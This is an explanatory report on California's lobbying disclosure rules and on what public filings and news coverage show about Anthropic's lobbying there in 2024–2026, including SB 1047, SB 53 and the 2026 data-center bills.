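# Anthropic's lobbying disclosures in California, 2024–2026

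## What must a company that lobbies in California disclose?

Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, and California's Legislature has been considering bills that would regulate such systems. Anthropic's lobbying reports are a public record of which bills it tried to influence and how much it spent doing so.

The duty to report comes from the Political Reform Act, which California voters passed by ballot initiative in June 1974. Companies send their reports to the Secretary of State, who publishes them in Cal-Access, an online database of campaign and lobbying reports. A separate agency, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), issues the forms and manuals and fines people who break the rules. Lathan (2026) reported in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years* that Cal-Access has had no significant makeover since the early 2000s and that the Secretary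 of State's office has again delayed its replacement, this time to February 16, 2027.

### Who has to register, and who has to file

The rules are based on "direct communication," which means testifying before state officials, talking or writing to them, or answering their questions. These officials are elected state officers, legislative officials, the members and directors of state agencies, and the agency staff who advise them.

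Under the FPPC's *Lobbying Filer* (2019), a chapter of the commission's lobbying manual, a contract lobbyist (someone who lobbies for clients) qualifies as a lobbyist by earning at least $2,000 in a calendar month for direct communication meant to influence a bill or regulation. Payments from different clients are added together, so in one of the manual's examples, an independent contractor who gets $1,500 from a corporation and $700 from a trade association must register. An in-house lobbyist, who is on the company's own payroll, qualifies by spending at least one-third of paid working hours in a calendar month on direct communication. The $2,000 threshold was still in effect in September 2026, according to the summary of current law in *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), written for the FPPC's commissioners.

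The one-third threshold is high enough that an employee who spends one working week in four talking to legislators is not a lobbyist under the Act.

A company becomes a lobbyist employer if it employs an in-house lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm (a business that lobbies for paying clients) to contact officials on its behalf. A company that authorizes a firm to lobby must file reports no matter how little it pays, but one that hires a firm only to track or draft legislation does not have to.

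A company that lobbies in California may have to file reports even if it doesn't register. According to the FPPC's *Registration Procedures* (2019), lobbyists, lobbying firms and companies with in-house lobbyists all file registration forms, and new lobbyists and firms must do so within ten days of qualifying. A company that only hires a firm instead signs a Form 602, which authorizes the firm to lobby for it, and the firm submits that form with its own registration. The California Secretary of State calls such a company a "Nonregistered Lobbyist Employer (Client of a Firm)" and still expects it to file a report every quarter. If Cal-Access shows no registration for a company, the company may therefore still have lobbied through a firm.

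A company that has neither a lobbyist nor a lobbying firm must still file Form 645 for any calendar quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state action, though it doesn't have to register. The $5,000 includes spending on advertisements that urge readers to contact the Governor, payments to a lobbying coalition, and the pay of any employee who spends 10 percent or more of a month's working time on the effort. An employee's travel costs count even if the employee spent less time than that. The FPPC calls such a company a "$5,000 filer". It can skip quarters in which it stays below the threshold, whereas a lobbyist employer must file every quarter, even when inactive.

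### Form 635, part by part

Form 635 is the lobbyist employer's quarterly report. Part I lists the bills and agency actions that the company "actively lobbied" during the quarter. Under the FPPC's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), another chapter of the manual, the company lists a bill if one of its owners, officers or employees, or its lobbying firm, contacted an official to influence the bill, or if the company instructed them to. The company leaves out bills that it only watched and bills that died before the quarter began. For agency actions, it names the agency. It may give a specific description instead of a bill or regulation number.

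Part II names the in-house lobbyists, each of whom attaches a report of their own (Form 615). The money is in Part III. The FPPC's manual includes a completed specimen for an imaginary trade group, the California Care Providers' Association:

| Line | What it covers | Specimen quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pay of in-house lobbyists | $62,021.04 |
| B | Payments to lobbying firms | $9,000.00 |
| C | Activity expenses | $12,616.80 |
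| D | Other payments to influence | $32,919.12 |
| | Grand total (A to D) | $116,556.96 |
| E | Testimony in certain Public Utilities Commission proceedings | $0 |

The association's payments to its lobbying firm made up less than a tenth of its spending. The grand total does not include Line E.

**In-house pay** is the part of a lobbyist's salary for time spent lobbying, so the company reports half the salary of someone who lobbies half the time. Stock options count if the company grants them instead of wages, which could matter at a technology company. Payroll taxes and contributions to health and retirement plans do not count. The company reports one total for all its in-house lobbyists.

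The company must report its payments to each lobbying firm separately, with columns for fees, reimbursed expenses and advances. It must list every firm authorized to lobby for it, even in a quarter when it paid that firm nothing.

**Activity expenses** are mostly meals, receptions and gifts that benefit officials or their families. Companies report these in fine detail. The specimen includes an $18.30 breakfast for a senator's chief of staff, with the date and the restaurant. Lobbyists and lobbying firms may give an official no more than $10 in gifts in a calendar month. That limit does not apply to the companies that employ them, according to the FPPC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). For gifts from other sources, the limit is $630 a year in 2025 and 2026.

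**Other payments to influence** covers spending that doesn't fit the other categories, and it can be large. It includes office overhead, the pay of employees who are not lobbyists but spend more than 10 percent of a month's working time on lobbying, and campaigns that urge other people to contact officials. The company attaches Form 640, where it reports overhead as a lump sum and itemizes payments of $2,500 or more. Part IV of Form 635 covers campaign contributions of $100 or more to state candidates and officeholders.

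A company reports two figures for its payments to lobbyists and lobbying firms, one for the quarter and one cumulative. The cumulative figure normally starts from January 1 of the current two-year legislative session, which begins in an odd-numbered year. If the company first qualified partway through the session, the figure starts from the first day of the quarter in which it qualified. The cumulative figure can span two calendar years, so it is not an annual total. Adding up cumulative figures from successive reports counts the same money several times.

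| Quarter | Report due |
|---|---|
| January to March | April 30 |
| April to June | July 31 |
| July to September | October 31 |
| October to December | January 31 |

A deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day, so reports for July to September 2026 were due on Monday, November 2, and those for the last quarter are due on February 1, 2027. The delay between lobbying and reporting matters most at the end of a session. Nakano noted that the Governor had until September 30, 2026, to sign or veto bills passed in the session's final weeks. A company could therefore lobby on a bill in August and report it a month after that deadline.

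An officer of the company, or an attorney or accountant acting for it, signs the report under penalty of perjury. Fines for late reports are small. In 2026 the FPPC fined Charlotte's Web, a company registered for the 2019–2020 session, $425 for one late employer report.

### How the company's report and the firm's report check each other

Lobbying firms file their own quarterly report, Form 625, which lists each client, what that client paid, and what the firm actively lobbied on for that client. A company's payment to its lobbying firm should therefore appear twice in Cal-Access, once in the company's report and once in the firm's. In recent guidance on payments connected with utility proceedings, the FPPC told firms that their reports "should mirror" how the client characterizes the same payments.

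For example, the California Target Book's *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), a page that reproduces Cal-Access data, collects the lobbying reports that mention SB 886, which one firm's report groups with "data center bills". Two of the entries for January to March 2026 concern the data-center company Stack Infrastructure. Stack's own report, #3136944, lists AB 1577, SB 886, SB 887 and SB 978, along with contacts with the Governor's office about data centers and energy infrastructure. Its firm, California Strategies & Advocacy, filed report #3143877, which lists the same four bills and two subjects in its entry for Stack. The firm's entry also lists fees of $10,000 for the quarter and $37,500 cumulatively.

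The two accounts of the lobbying match. The Target Book's table has no dollar amounts for employers' reports, so checking the money requires Stack's Form 635, where the section on payments to lobbying firms should show the same $10,000 and $37,500. If it does not, one side made a mistake or the two counted a payment in different quarters.

Subtracting the $10,000 from the cumulative figure leaves $27,500, which must be what Stack paid the firm in 2025. Four quarters at $10,000 would have come to $40,000, so Stack either hired the firm partway through 2025 or paid it a lower rate that year.

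The client's list of bills can be longer than its firm's, because the client must also include bills that its own staff or another firm worked on. Energy Action Fund listed nine bills for the same quarter, while its firm, Fenton Strategies, listed five of them. In the FPPC's specimen forms, too, the association lists five bills and its firm three. A bill that appears in the firm's report but not in the client's would be a warning sign.

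A lobbying firm can also be paid in a different quarter from the one in which it did the work, so low payments in a quarter are weak evidence of little lobbying. The firm reports a fee in the quarter when it receives the money, with a note if it did the work earlier. In early 2026, for example, the lobbying firm AJW listed four bills for the NRDC Action Fund but reported receiving nothing that quarter and $32,188 for the session to date.

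Searching by bill number can turn up the wrong bill, because filers cite bills without the session and later sessions reuse the same numbers. A report that mentions "SB 886" may concern an older law that someone is still lobbying over, and the only way to tell is to read the rest of the entry.

### What stays out of the reports

Neither form links an amount to a particular bill. Stack's $10,000 covers four bills and two subjects, and nobody outside the company and its lobbying firm can tell how much went to each. Larger companies' reports are even harder to interpret. Amazon's report for the same quarter lists 18 bills, followed only by the words "Healthcare; Antitrust; Artificial Intelligence."

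A filer also does not state whether it supported or opposed a bill. Amazon and Earthjustice, an environmental law group, both list SB 886, and their entries look alike. Readers have to find a company's position in other sources, such as its letters to legislators or its public statements.

Contacts below the thresholds are partly disclosed. Once a company is a lobbyist employer, it must list a bill on its disclosure form even if the only contact was a single call from its chief executive to a legislator, but the form has no place for the caller's name, the legislator's name or the date. Under the FPPC's rules, an employee who meets officials as a subject expert alongside the employer's registered lobbyist is not engaged in "direct communication". A company that has no lobbyist or lobbying firm and spends less than $5,000 in a quarter files nothing.

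Lobbying by a trade association is reported under the association's name. The Data Center Coalition paid one firm $26,000 in the first quarter of 2026, and the entry does not list the coalition's members. The Act does not cover lobbying of Congress or city governments. In one of the FPPC's examples, a client pays a firm $50,000, including $10,000 for lobbying Congress and $25,000 for a court case, and the firm reports the remaining $15,000.

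The Act also generally doesn't cover sales to the state, which matters for a company whose product government departments might buy. It covers attempts to influence "administrative action", which means rules and regulations, along with certain ratemaking and quasi-legislative proceedings. The FPPC's *§ 18202. Definitions. Quasi-Legislative Administrative Action* excludes proceedings in which an agency buys goods or services or awards a contract. In one of the manual's examples, which is close to the case of an AI developer, a corporation hires a man solely to win a contract to provide computer services to the Department of General Services, and he is not a lobbyist. The main exception is for contracts to invest state pension money. A salesperson who also pressed officials to change a bill or a regulation would have to count that part of the work.

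Some of these requirements will change under SB 459, a 2022 law that takes effect one year after the Secretary of State certifies the replacement for Cal-Access (FPPC, *Sections of the Political Reform Act with a Future Operative Date*, 2026). Filers will then have to give a bill's number if it has one. A company that hires a new firm in the last 60 days before the Legislature adjourns, and pays or promises it $5,000 or more to influence legislation, will have to report that within 48 hours. Filers will also have to state a position, such as "support" or "oppose unless amended", when they report spending on advertisements about a particular bill or regulation, but still not for private meetings with legislators.

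## When did Anthropic's filings begin, and who lobbies for it?

Anthropic most likely began reporting lobbying in California in 2025. The evidence comes from two articles by the news outlet CalMatters, neither of which names the people or firms that lobby for the company.

Anthropic first reported lobbying expenses in California in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (March 2026). OpenAI had started a year earlier. CalMatters' *The data center backlash is here* (August 28, 2026) reported that Anthropic sent its first lobbyists to Sacramento in 2025.

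The articles agree, but the second is weak confirmation of the first because the same newsroom produced both, probably from the same filings. Neither article gives the quarter in which Anthropic started. Its first report was due on April 30, 2025 if it started in January to March 2025, and on February 2, 2026 if it started in the last quarter of that year. Anthropic's earliest Form 635 would show the quarter.

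Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). A California start in the same year would fit an expansion into state lobbying, but the New York registration doesn't show when Anthropic began lobbying in California.

### What the state's own lists show

The California Secretary of State's *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (2023) does not list Anthropic among lobbyist employers. That list includes companies that only hire an outside firm, such as Apple, which appears with the firm California Advocates and no lobbyists of its own. Anthropic should therefore have had an entry even if it had only authorized a firm to lobby for it by then.

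The directory's preface is dated August 2023, so Anthropic's absence from it can't be used to test whether the company lobbied in 2024. OpenAI is also absent, although CalMatters found that it reported lobbying in 2024. The directory supports only the conclusion that Anthropic was probably not a lobbyist employer in the summer of 2023.

A later edition of the directory would be a better test of CalMatters' date. The California Secretary of State's *Historical Lobbying Reports*, a page of archived documents, includes a directory labelled 2024–2025. If an edition from late 2024 lists OpenAI but not Anthropic, that would be good evidence for the date.

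The FPPC also has a list of employers for the 2023–2024 session. On February 12, 2025, it drew lots to choose which employers to audit on their reports for 2023 and 2024, and its *Lobbyist Employers* (2025) records the draw. A longer FPPC list with the same title gives each employer a draw number. Anthropic is not on that list, which is alphabetical and goes directly from Antares Capital (number 62) to Antin Infrastructure Partners (number 63).

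Anthropic's absence proves little, because Amazon and Google are also missing, and Google was one of the period's big spenders. CalMatters put Google's 2024 spending at $10 million, which went toward defeating AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism.

The audit list probably covers only employers with in-house lobbyists. Antares Capital and the American Heart Association, which are on the list, have their own lobbyists in the 2023 directory. Apple, American Express and Amgen, which are not on the list, have only outside firms in the directory. The Arc of California, a disability group, is an exception. It is on the list although the directory shows it with only an outside firm, perhaps because it hired a lobbyist after August 2023. If the list does cover only employers with in-house lobbyists, Anthropic's absence from it suggests that the company had no registered in-house lobbyist in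 2023–2024, but does not show whether it hired a firm.

### How Anthropic could influence SB 1047 without a lobbyist report

In 2024, Anthropic publicly tried to change SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. That seems to conflict with a 2025 start for its lobbying filings.

The final version of the bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. From 2026 they would also have needed an independent audit every year.

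On July 23, 2024, Anthropic wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold developers liable for catastrophes they caused, and to treat the quality of a developer's safety plan as one factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, from the bill.

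The committee amended the bill in mid-August, removing the Frontier Model Division and limiting the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Wiener said the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns, though they did not include everything it had requested.

On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweighed its costs. Amodei added that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Anthropic (2025) endorsed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, a year later. In that endorsement,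 it called SB 1047 California's "previous attempt at AI regulation" and said it had considered that bill's lessons.

Anthropic could have done all this without becoming a lobbyist employer. Two letters and some meetings might take much less than the third of a month's working time that makes an employee a lobbyist. If no employee reached that threshold and Anthropic hired no firm to contact officials, it did not have to file Form 635.

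Anthropic may still have owed a Form 645 as a "$5,000 filer" for July to September 2024, the quarter in which it sent both letters. The form was due on October 31. The letters would have cost little to send, so whether Anthropic owed the form depends mainly on the pay of any employees who spent at least a tenth of their time on the bill.

A well-paid employee could reach $5,000 quickly. Anthropic's later job advertisement for a *Regional State and Local Affairs Lead, Western States* gave a salary range starting at $265,000 a year. If someone on that salary had spent a tenth of their time on SB 1047 over the quarter, that work would have cost $6,625, enough to require a report. At $150,000 a year, it would have cost $3,750, and Anthropic would have needed other spending to reach the threshold.

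The amount of time Anthropic's staff spent on the bill is not publicly known, so it is unclear whether the company owed a report. CalMatters says 2025 was the first year Anthropic reported expenses, which implies that the company filed no Form 645 for 2024, if the CalMatters analysis covered that form as well as Form 635. Even then, a missing report would not show that Anthropic broke the rules, because it may have spent less than $5,000.

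OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, did report lobbying that year. CalMatters put the total at nearly $140,000 but did not say how much of it concerned the bill. The two companies' records may differ because they organized their lobbying differently, so the gap is poor evidence that Anthropic made less effort to influence the bill.

Anthropic's later reports are unlikely to fill the gap, because the bill was dead by 2025. A search for "SB 1047" in reports from 2026 could also find a different bill with the same number. Senate bill numbers had passed 1047 again by then, as one of the data center bills CalMatters covered was SB 1168.

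### Who lobbies for Anthropic

It is unclear who lobbies for Anthropic in California or when the company hired them. CalMatters referred to Anthropic's "first lobbyists" in 2025 and to "a lobbyist" the company paid to influence decisions on data centers in 2026. Either phrase could describe Anthropic's own employees or those of an outside firm.

CalMatters reported that Anthropic spent nearly $90,000 in the first half of 2026, or about $15,000 a month. That could be either a lobbying firm's monthly fee or about two-thirds of the pay of one employee at the bottom of the advertised salary range, which would fit an in-house lobbyist who also had other duties.

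Anthropic advertised for someone in San Francisco to lead its dealings with state and local governments across the western United States. The job site removed the advertisement on February 17, 2026, but the removal does not show that Anthropic filled the post or that anyone hired for it registered as a lobbyist.

Anthropic's entry in a directory for the 2025–2026 session would probably answer the question. In the 2023 directory, an employer's entry lists its in-house lobbyists and its lobbying firms under separate headings. Some employers have both, such as Pacific Gas and Electric, whose entry lists three of each. A lobbying firm's own entry lists its lobbyists and clients. The first name in an employer's entry is that of the officer or agent responsible for the filing, who may not be a lobbyist. For Pacific Gas and Electric, that person is an outside attorney.

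If Anthropic uses a lobbying firm, the Form 602 would help date the engagement. Anthropic's federal lobbying reports can't replace the California records, because a company may use different lobbyists in Congress and in Sacramento.

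## How much has Anthropic reported spending, and on which bills?

Anthropic reported spending more than $200,000 on lobbying in California in 2025 and nearly $90,000 in the first six months of 2026. CalMatters took both figures from the state's lobbying filings and rounded them. It did not break them down by quarter or separate lobbyists' pay from payments to lobbying firms and other payments.

Half of the 2025 total is just over $100,000, so Anthropic's spending in early 2026 was at least a tenth below its average pace for 2025. The drop was more than half if Anthropic only started reporting in July 2025, because it would have spent the whole $200,000 in six months.

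The 2025 total also includes August and September, when bills pile up, while the 2026 total does not. Amazon's spending slowed too, from more than $1.7 million in 2025 to a little over $500,000 in the first half of 2026, about 40 percent below its 2025 pace. Lower spending in the first half of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was losing interest in lobbying in Sacramento.

The report for July to September 2026, due on November 2, would help because it covers the weeks when the Legislature passed seven data center bills and the Governor signed them. No news outlet seems to have published Anthropic's total for that quarter.

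### Compared with other companies

CalMatters' two articles give these totals for lobbying in California:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 | Nearly $90,000 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | Over $155,000 | Not given |
| Amazon | Not given | Over $1.7 million | Over $500,000 |
| Google | $10 million | Over $3.5 million | Not given |
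| Meta | Not given | At least $4.6 million | Not given |

Anthropic outspent OpenAI by roughly $45,000 in its first year of reporting. Both spent far less than the older technology companies. In 2025, Meta spent about 23 times as much as Anthropic, and Google about 17 times as much. Anthropic's total was close to the $200,000 spent by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Lobbying is only part of what these companies spend on California politics. CalMatters counted more than $39 million in such spending by AI and cryptocurrency companies in 2025, including campaign contributions and donations to nonprofits made at officials' request. Meta spent nearly $30 million of that, mostly on contributions to political committees. Anthropic's lobbying spending equaled about 0.5% of the $39 million.

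### Compared with Anthropic's federal lobbying

Anthropic spends far more on lobbying in Washington than in California. It spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026.

| Period | California | Federal | California as a share of federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $200,000 | $3.1 million | About 6.5% |
| January to June 2026 | Nearly $90,000 | Over $3.5 million | About 2.5% |

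California's share fell almost entirely because federal spending grew. If Anthropic had kept spending in California at its 2025 pace, the state's share for 2026 would still have been only about 2.9 percent. Federal spending was already rising in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put it at $1.1 million in the last quarter of that year, about five times what Anthropic spent in California all year.

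Federal law counts many contacts about government contracts as lobbying, while California's rules mostly exclude them. That difference could explain some of the gap between the two sets of reports, but probably not most of it.

### SB 53, the bill Anthropic endorsed

Among California bills, Anthropic's position is clearest on SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis for the final Senate vote, the bill requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report violations and sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) noted that developers must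 carry out their safety protocols as well as write them.

SB 53 was a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. After the veto, he convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 drew on the recommendations in its June 2025 report. Another analysis from the California Legislature called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

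Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after the Assembly's last major amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. In a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without the bill, developers under competitive pressure might cut back on their voluntary safety disclosures.

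That argument also fits Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so the law would cost it relatively little and would hold its competitors to a similar standard. The argument may still be right, but the endorsement is limited evidence of how Anthropic would treat a bill that imposed large new costs on it.

Much of the industry opposed the bill. The California Assembly's committee analysis of September 11, 2025 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless its author amended it. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, according to the analysis. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it became Chapter 138 of that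 year's laws, according to CalMatters' bill database.

It is not publicly established whether Anthropic's lobbying reports list SB 53, but there is good reason to expect that one does. The Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter, and committee staff normally compile such lists from letters of support, so Anthropic probably wrote to the committee or spoke to its staff. A letter to a committee is a contact with an official, whereas an endorsement on a company's website is not by itself.

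The report for July to September 2025 is the one to check for SB 53. Anthropic had to list the bill there if it was a lobbyist employer by then and contacted legislators about it. If Anthropic became one only in the last quarter of the year, SB 53 could be missing from all its reports, because Newsom had already signed it. Whether the bill appears would therefore also help to show when Anthropic began lobbying.

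Even a report that listed SB 53 would not show whether Anthropic had asked for any of the September amendments. Letters to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, would be better evidence.

### The seven data-center bills

Data centers are the only subject that CalMatters connects to Anthropic's lobbying in 2026. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that on September 21, 2026, Newsom signed all seven data center bills that the Legislature had been considering.

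| Purpose | Bill | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Shift grid costs | SB 886, AB 2383 | Set separate terms for connecting and supplying large data centers, so that other customers don't pay for them |
| Shift grid costs | SB 1168 | Directs the utilities commission to examine data centers' energy use and protect other customers from rate increases |
| Disclose water and other resource use | AB 2469 | Bars local approval of a new or expanded data center until the developer discloses its projected water use |
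| Disclose water and other resource use | AB 2619 | Requires reports on water use at existing data centers |
| Disclose water and other resource use | AB 1577 | Requires data-center owners to report to the California Energy Commission |
| Require environmental review | SB 887 | Ends blanket exemptions from review and offers a faster process to projects that meet strict conditions |

Anthropic needs data centers to train large AI models, whether it builds them or rents space, so any of these laws could raise its costs in California. The bills on grid costs probably matter most. Utilities normally spread the cost of new transmission lines for a data center across all their customers, but SB 886 and AB 2383 move more of that cost to the data center. They also address stranded costs, which arise when a utility builds equipment for a customer that then leaves or uses less power than it promised.

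Lawmakers announced a compromise on those two bills on August 28, and Newsom took part in the talks, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The final votes on SB 886 were 28 to 10 in the Senate and 49 to 7 in the Assembly, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla reported. SB 1168 passed the Senate 38 to 0 after a unanimous vote in the Assembly, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

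AB 1577 covers more than water. A developer applying for a local permit would also have to state the data center's expected annual energy consumption and sound levels, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577* (2026), which analyzed the June version of the bill. The two water bills, AB 2469 and AB 2619, differ mainly in timing. Industry Insider, a publication on government technology, described AB 2469 as covering estimates for new data centers and AB 2619 as covering continuing reports from existing ones.

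SB 887 changes the California Environmental Quality Act, which makes public agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Data centers can no longer use the act's categorical exemptions, which cover types of projects that the state presumes harmless. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), also lets the Governor certify a data center for faster review. To qualify, the developer must pay in advance the full cost of connecting to the grid, and the data center must not increase fossil fuel use in the state. The data center must have enough zero-carbon energy storage to meet its forecast peak demand for at least four hours. It must also run entirely on zero-carbon electricity within five years of opening, with three-quarters of that electricity coming from new sources.

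The laws are a sharp change from 2025, when the Legislature considered four data-center bills and only one became law, after being narrowed to require just a study. Newsom also vetoed a water disclosure bill because he wanted to better understand its effects on businesses and consumers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*. Public opposition to data centers grew in the meantime.

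It is hard to tell from the outcome what Anthropic wanted. If it hoped to stop the bills, it failed, but if it wanted changes to them, it might have got some in the August compromise.

### Did Anthropic oppose the data-center bills?

CalMatters described a push by companies "hoping to stop or defang seven bills" and counted Anthropic among the "pro-data-center spenders". An Anthropic spokesperson told CalMatters that the company neither supports nor opposes any specific bills in California. The spokesperson must have meant 2026 bills, since Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 in 2025.

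The two accounts are compatible. A company can want more data centers and ask legislators for changes to a bill without taking a formal position on it. An AI developer might do this with SB 887 because it could dislike losing the exemptions but welcome the faster review.

The evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the bills is weak. CalMatters cites no letter or testimony in which Anthropic opposed any of them. It has much better evidence about the Data Center Coalition, which told lawmakers and the Governor's office that it opposed nearly every bill regulating data centers. Matthew Freedman, an attorney at the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, named the coalition among the strongest opponents, along with the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Chamber of Commerce. Freedman called these groups a mouthpiece for the technology industry, but they don't always speak for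 Anthropic, since the Leadership Group and the Chamber had taken the opposite side from it on SB 53.

Anthropic paid a lobbyist to influence legislators on data centers, but the spokesperson didn't say in the statement what the lobbyist asked for. CalMatters found no filings showing that Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft had lobbied legislators directly on data centers during the session.

Anthropic's filings don't show how much, if anything, it spent opposing the bills, because they give neither a position nor an amount for each one. The Data Center Coalition spent roughly $60,000 in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic's $90,000 would have been enough to pay for a serious campaign against the bills. But the money could also have gone almost entirely to AI safety, which the spokesperson named as another subject the company wanted to work on with lawmakers. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric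 told CalMatters that less than 5 percent of its lobbying spending between April and June concerned data centers, but Anthropic has given no such figure.

The filings should show which bills Anthropic reported lobbying on. The California Target Book's list of reports that mention SB 886 covers January to March 2026. It contains 18 reports from employers and coalitions and 13 entries from lobbying firms about their clients, and Anthropic does not appear in either group.

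That is some evidence that Anthropic was not lobbying on SB 886 early in the year, but the list has gaps. Four of the 13 clients appear only in their firms' entries, although each should have filed its own report: Pacific Gas and Electric, the Data Center Coalition, the Western States Petroleum Association and the California Large Energy Consumers Association. Their own reports may describe the subject in words or list the bills in a way that the search missed. Anthropic could be missing for the same reason. If its report listed only "data centers", a search for the bill number would not find it, but CalMatters could still have concluded from it that Anthropic lobbied on the subject.

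The list also stops in March. Anthropic could have started lobbying on SB 886 in the spring, when the Senate was still amending the bill, or during the negotiations in August. A report that named only one of the other six bills would not be on the list. So no publicly available filing connects Anthropic to any of the seven bills by number or rules out that it lobbied on them.

Committee analyses are a better place to look for Anthropic's position because they list a bill's supporters and opponents, as the Assembly's analysis of SB 53 did. If Anthropic is on none of the lists for the seven data-center bills, that would support the spokesperson's account, though the company could still have requested amendments privately.

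### The agreement to sell Claude to the state

In June 2026, Anthropic and California reached an agreement that lets state agencies buy Claude at half price. Anthropic was therefore negotiating with the state as a supplier in the same half-year that it reported spending nearly $90,000 on lobbying.

The talks probably don't appear in the lobbying reports, because state purchasing generally falls outside "administrative action". Anthropic would not have to count the pay of non-lobbyist employees who only negotiated the price and terms. The $90,000 therefore probably leaves out most of what Anthropic spent to reach the agreement.

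Lobbying for money in the state budget is different, because the budget is a bill. Google's lobbying in 2025, for example, covered "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". If Anthropic had asked legislators to fund agencies' AI purchases or change the state's purchasing laws, it would have had to disclose that. Any such contact between April and June 2026 belongs in the report that was due on July 31.
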